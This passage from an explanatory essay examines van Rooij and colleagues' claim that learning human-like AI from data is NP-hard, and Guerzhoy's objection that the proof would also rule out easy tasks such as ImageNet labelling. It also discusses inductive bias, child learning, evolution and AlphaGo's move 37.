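2. Give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because of the promise. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no such program.
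5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

"Intractable" here means *NP-hard*. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody has been able to solve quickly, such as finding the best possible timetable. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, though nobody has proved it.

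van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, and will at best be a "decoy". It may seem human in casual tests, but they expect it to be wrong in exponentially many situations, and careful testing to reveal this. They don't think engineers can get round the problem by building one ability at a time, because combining the parts would then be intractable.

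### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the meaning of D changes during the proof. In the description of Dr Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But in step 2 the learning method receives pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method might learn human behaviour easily but fail on arbitrary pairs. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades.

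A secret code is an example of something unlearnable. Suppose someone encrypts each string with a good cipher and reports the last digit of the result. Anyone with the key can calculate the answer quickly, but a learner without the key will do no better than chance in any reasonable time. People don't normally choose what to say or eat this way. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, a program that predicts people's chess moves can ignore illegal moves.

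Guerzhoy shows the fault in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. Every step still works, so the proof would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But programs learned to do this more than a decade ago.

Guerzhoy's second example is learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for pictures of any size, yet the same proof would imply that it is intractable. The example avoids a reply that a defender could make to the ImageNet one, that intractability concerns what happens as situations get larger, while ImageNet is one collection with pictures of limited size.

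van Rooij and colleagues were fairly open about the first half of this problem. They call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and say it has no special connection to human cognition. Their paper also contains material for an answer, since they stress that people can think about an unlimited range of subjects and, with pen and paper, can compute anything that is computable. Human behaviour might then include the hard cases, because somebody could sit down and encrypt strings by hand.

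Guerzhoy doubts that this repair works. It isn't obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms. When they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps could be part of the data, which may make the task much easier to learn. And if the only unlearnable behaviour is encryption with a secret key, the result isn't very interesting, because another person couldn't predict that behaviour either. There seems to be no published proof that closes the gap.

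He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable. Human behaviour might be intractable to learn, but a proof of this would need a mathematical description of what makes it human. It would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suited photographs, because they detected the same small features everywhere in a picture. Nobody has ruled out a bias that would suit human behaviour.

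### Childhood, evolution and science

Children are a difficulty for the proof as it stands, because they learn human-like behaviour from a limited number of examples in years rather than billions of years. If the theorem applied to every way of learning from human behaviour, children couldn't learn this behaviour either.

The natural defence is that children don't start from nothing, because evolution gave their brains a strong bias towards the things people say and do. That is probably true, but it implies that a suitable bias makes the problem manageable. The argument would then have to show that engineers can't find such a bias, and the theorem doesn't show this.

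Evolution is a less clear counterexample. It had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, and it had no existing behaviour to match. Hitting a target chosen in advance is much harder than producing something that later becomes the standard, just as any given player is very unlikely to win a lottery although somebody usually does. Van Rooij and colleagues can therefore say that evolution never solved Dr Ingenia's problem, but engineers who want a machine that can run a laboratory or repair a roof don't have to solve it either.

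The proof may also rule out too much science. According to *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij showed in 2021 that inferring the mental processes behind people's behaviour is intractable even with perfect data, and that in some cases no algorithm can do it. Three of the four also co-wrote the 2024 paper. They still recommend doing cognitive science, but slowly and with careful theory, and they say that nobody can automate it.

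This is a reasonable attitude, but engineers can take it too. An intractability result rules out a fast method that works in every case, but people often succeed in the cases they care about. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that no shorter one exists.

van Rooij and colleagues are right that being possible in principle doesn't make AGI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. But even a repaired theorem would limit only how closely a machine can resemble people, which is different from how well it can perform. A test of human-likeness would probably count AlphaGo's move 37 as a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.
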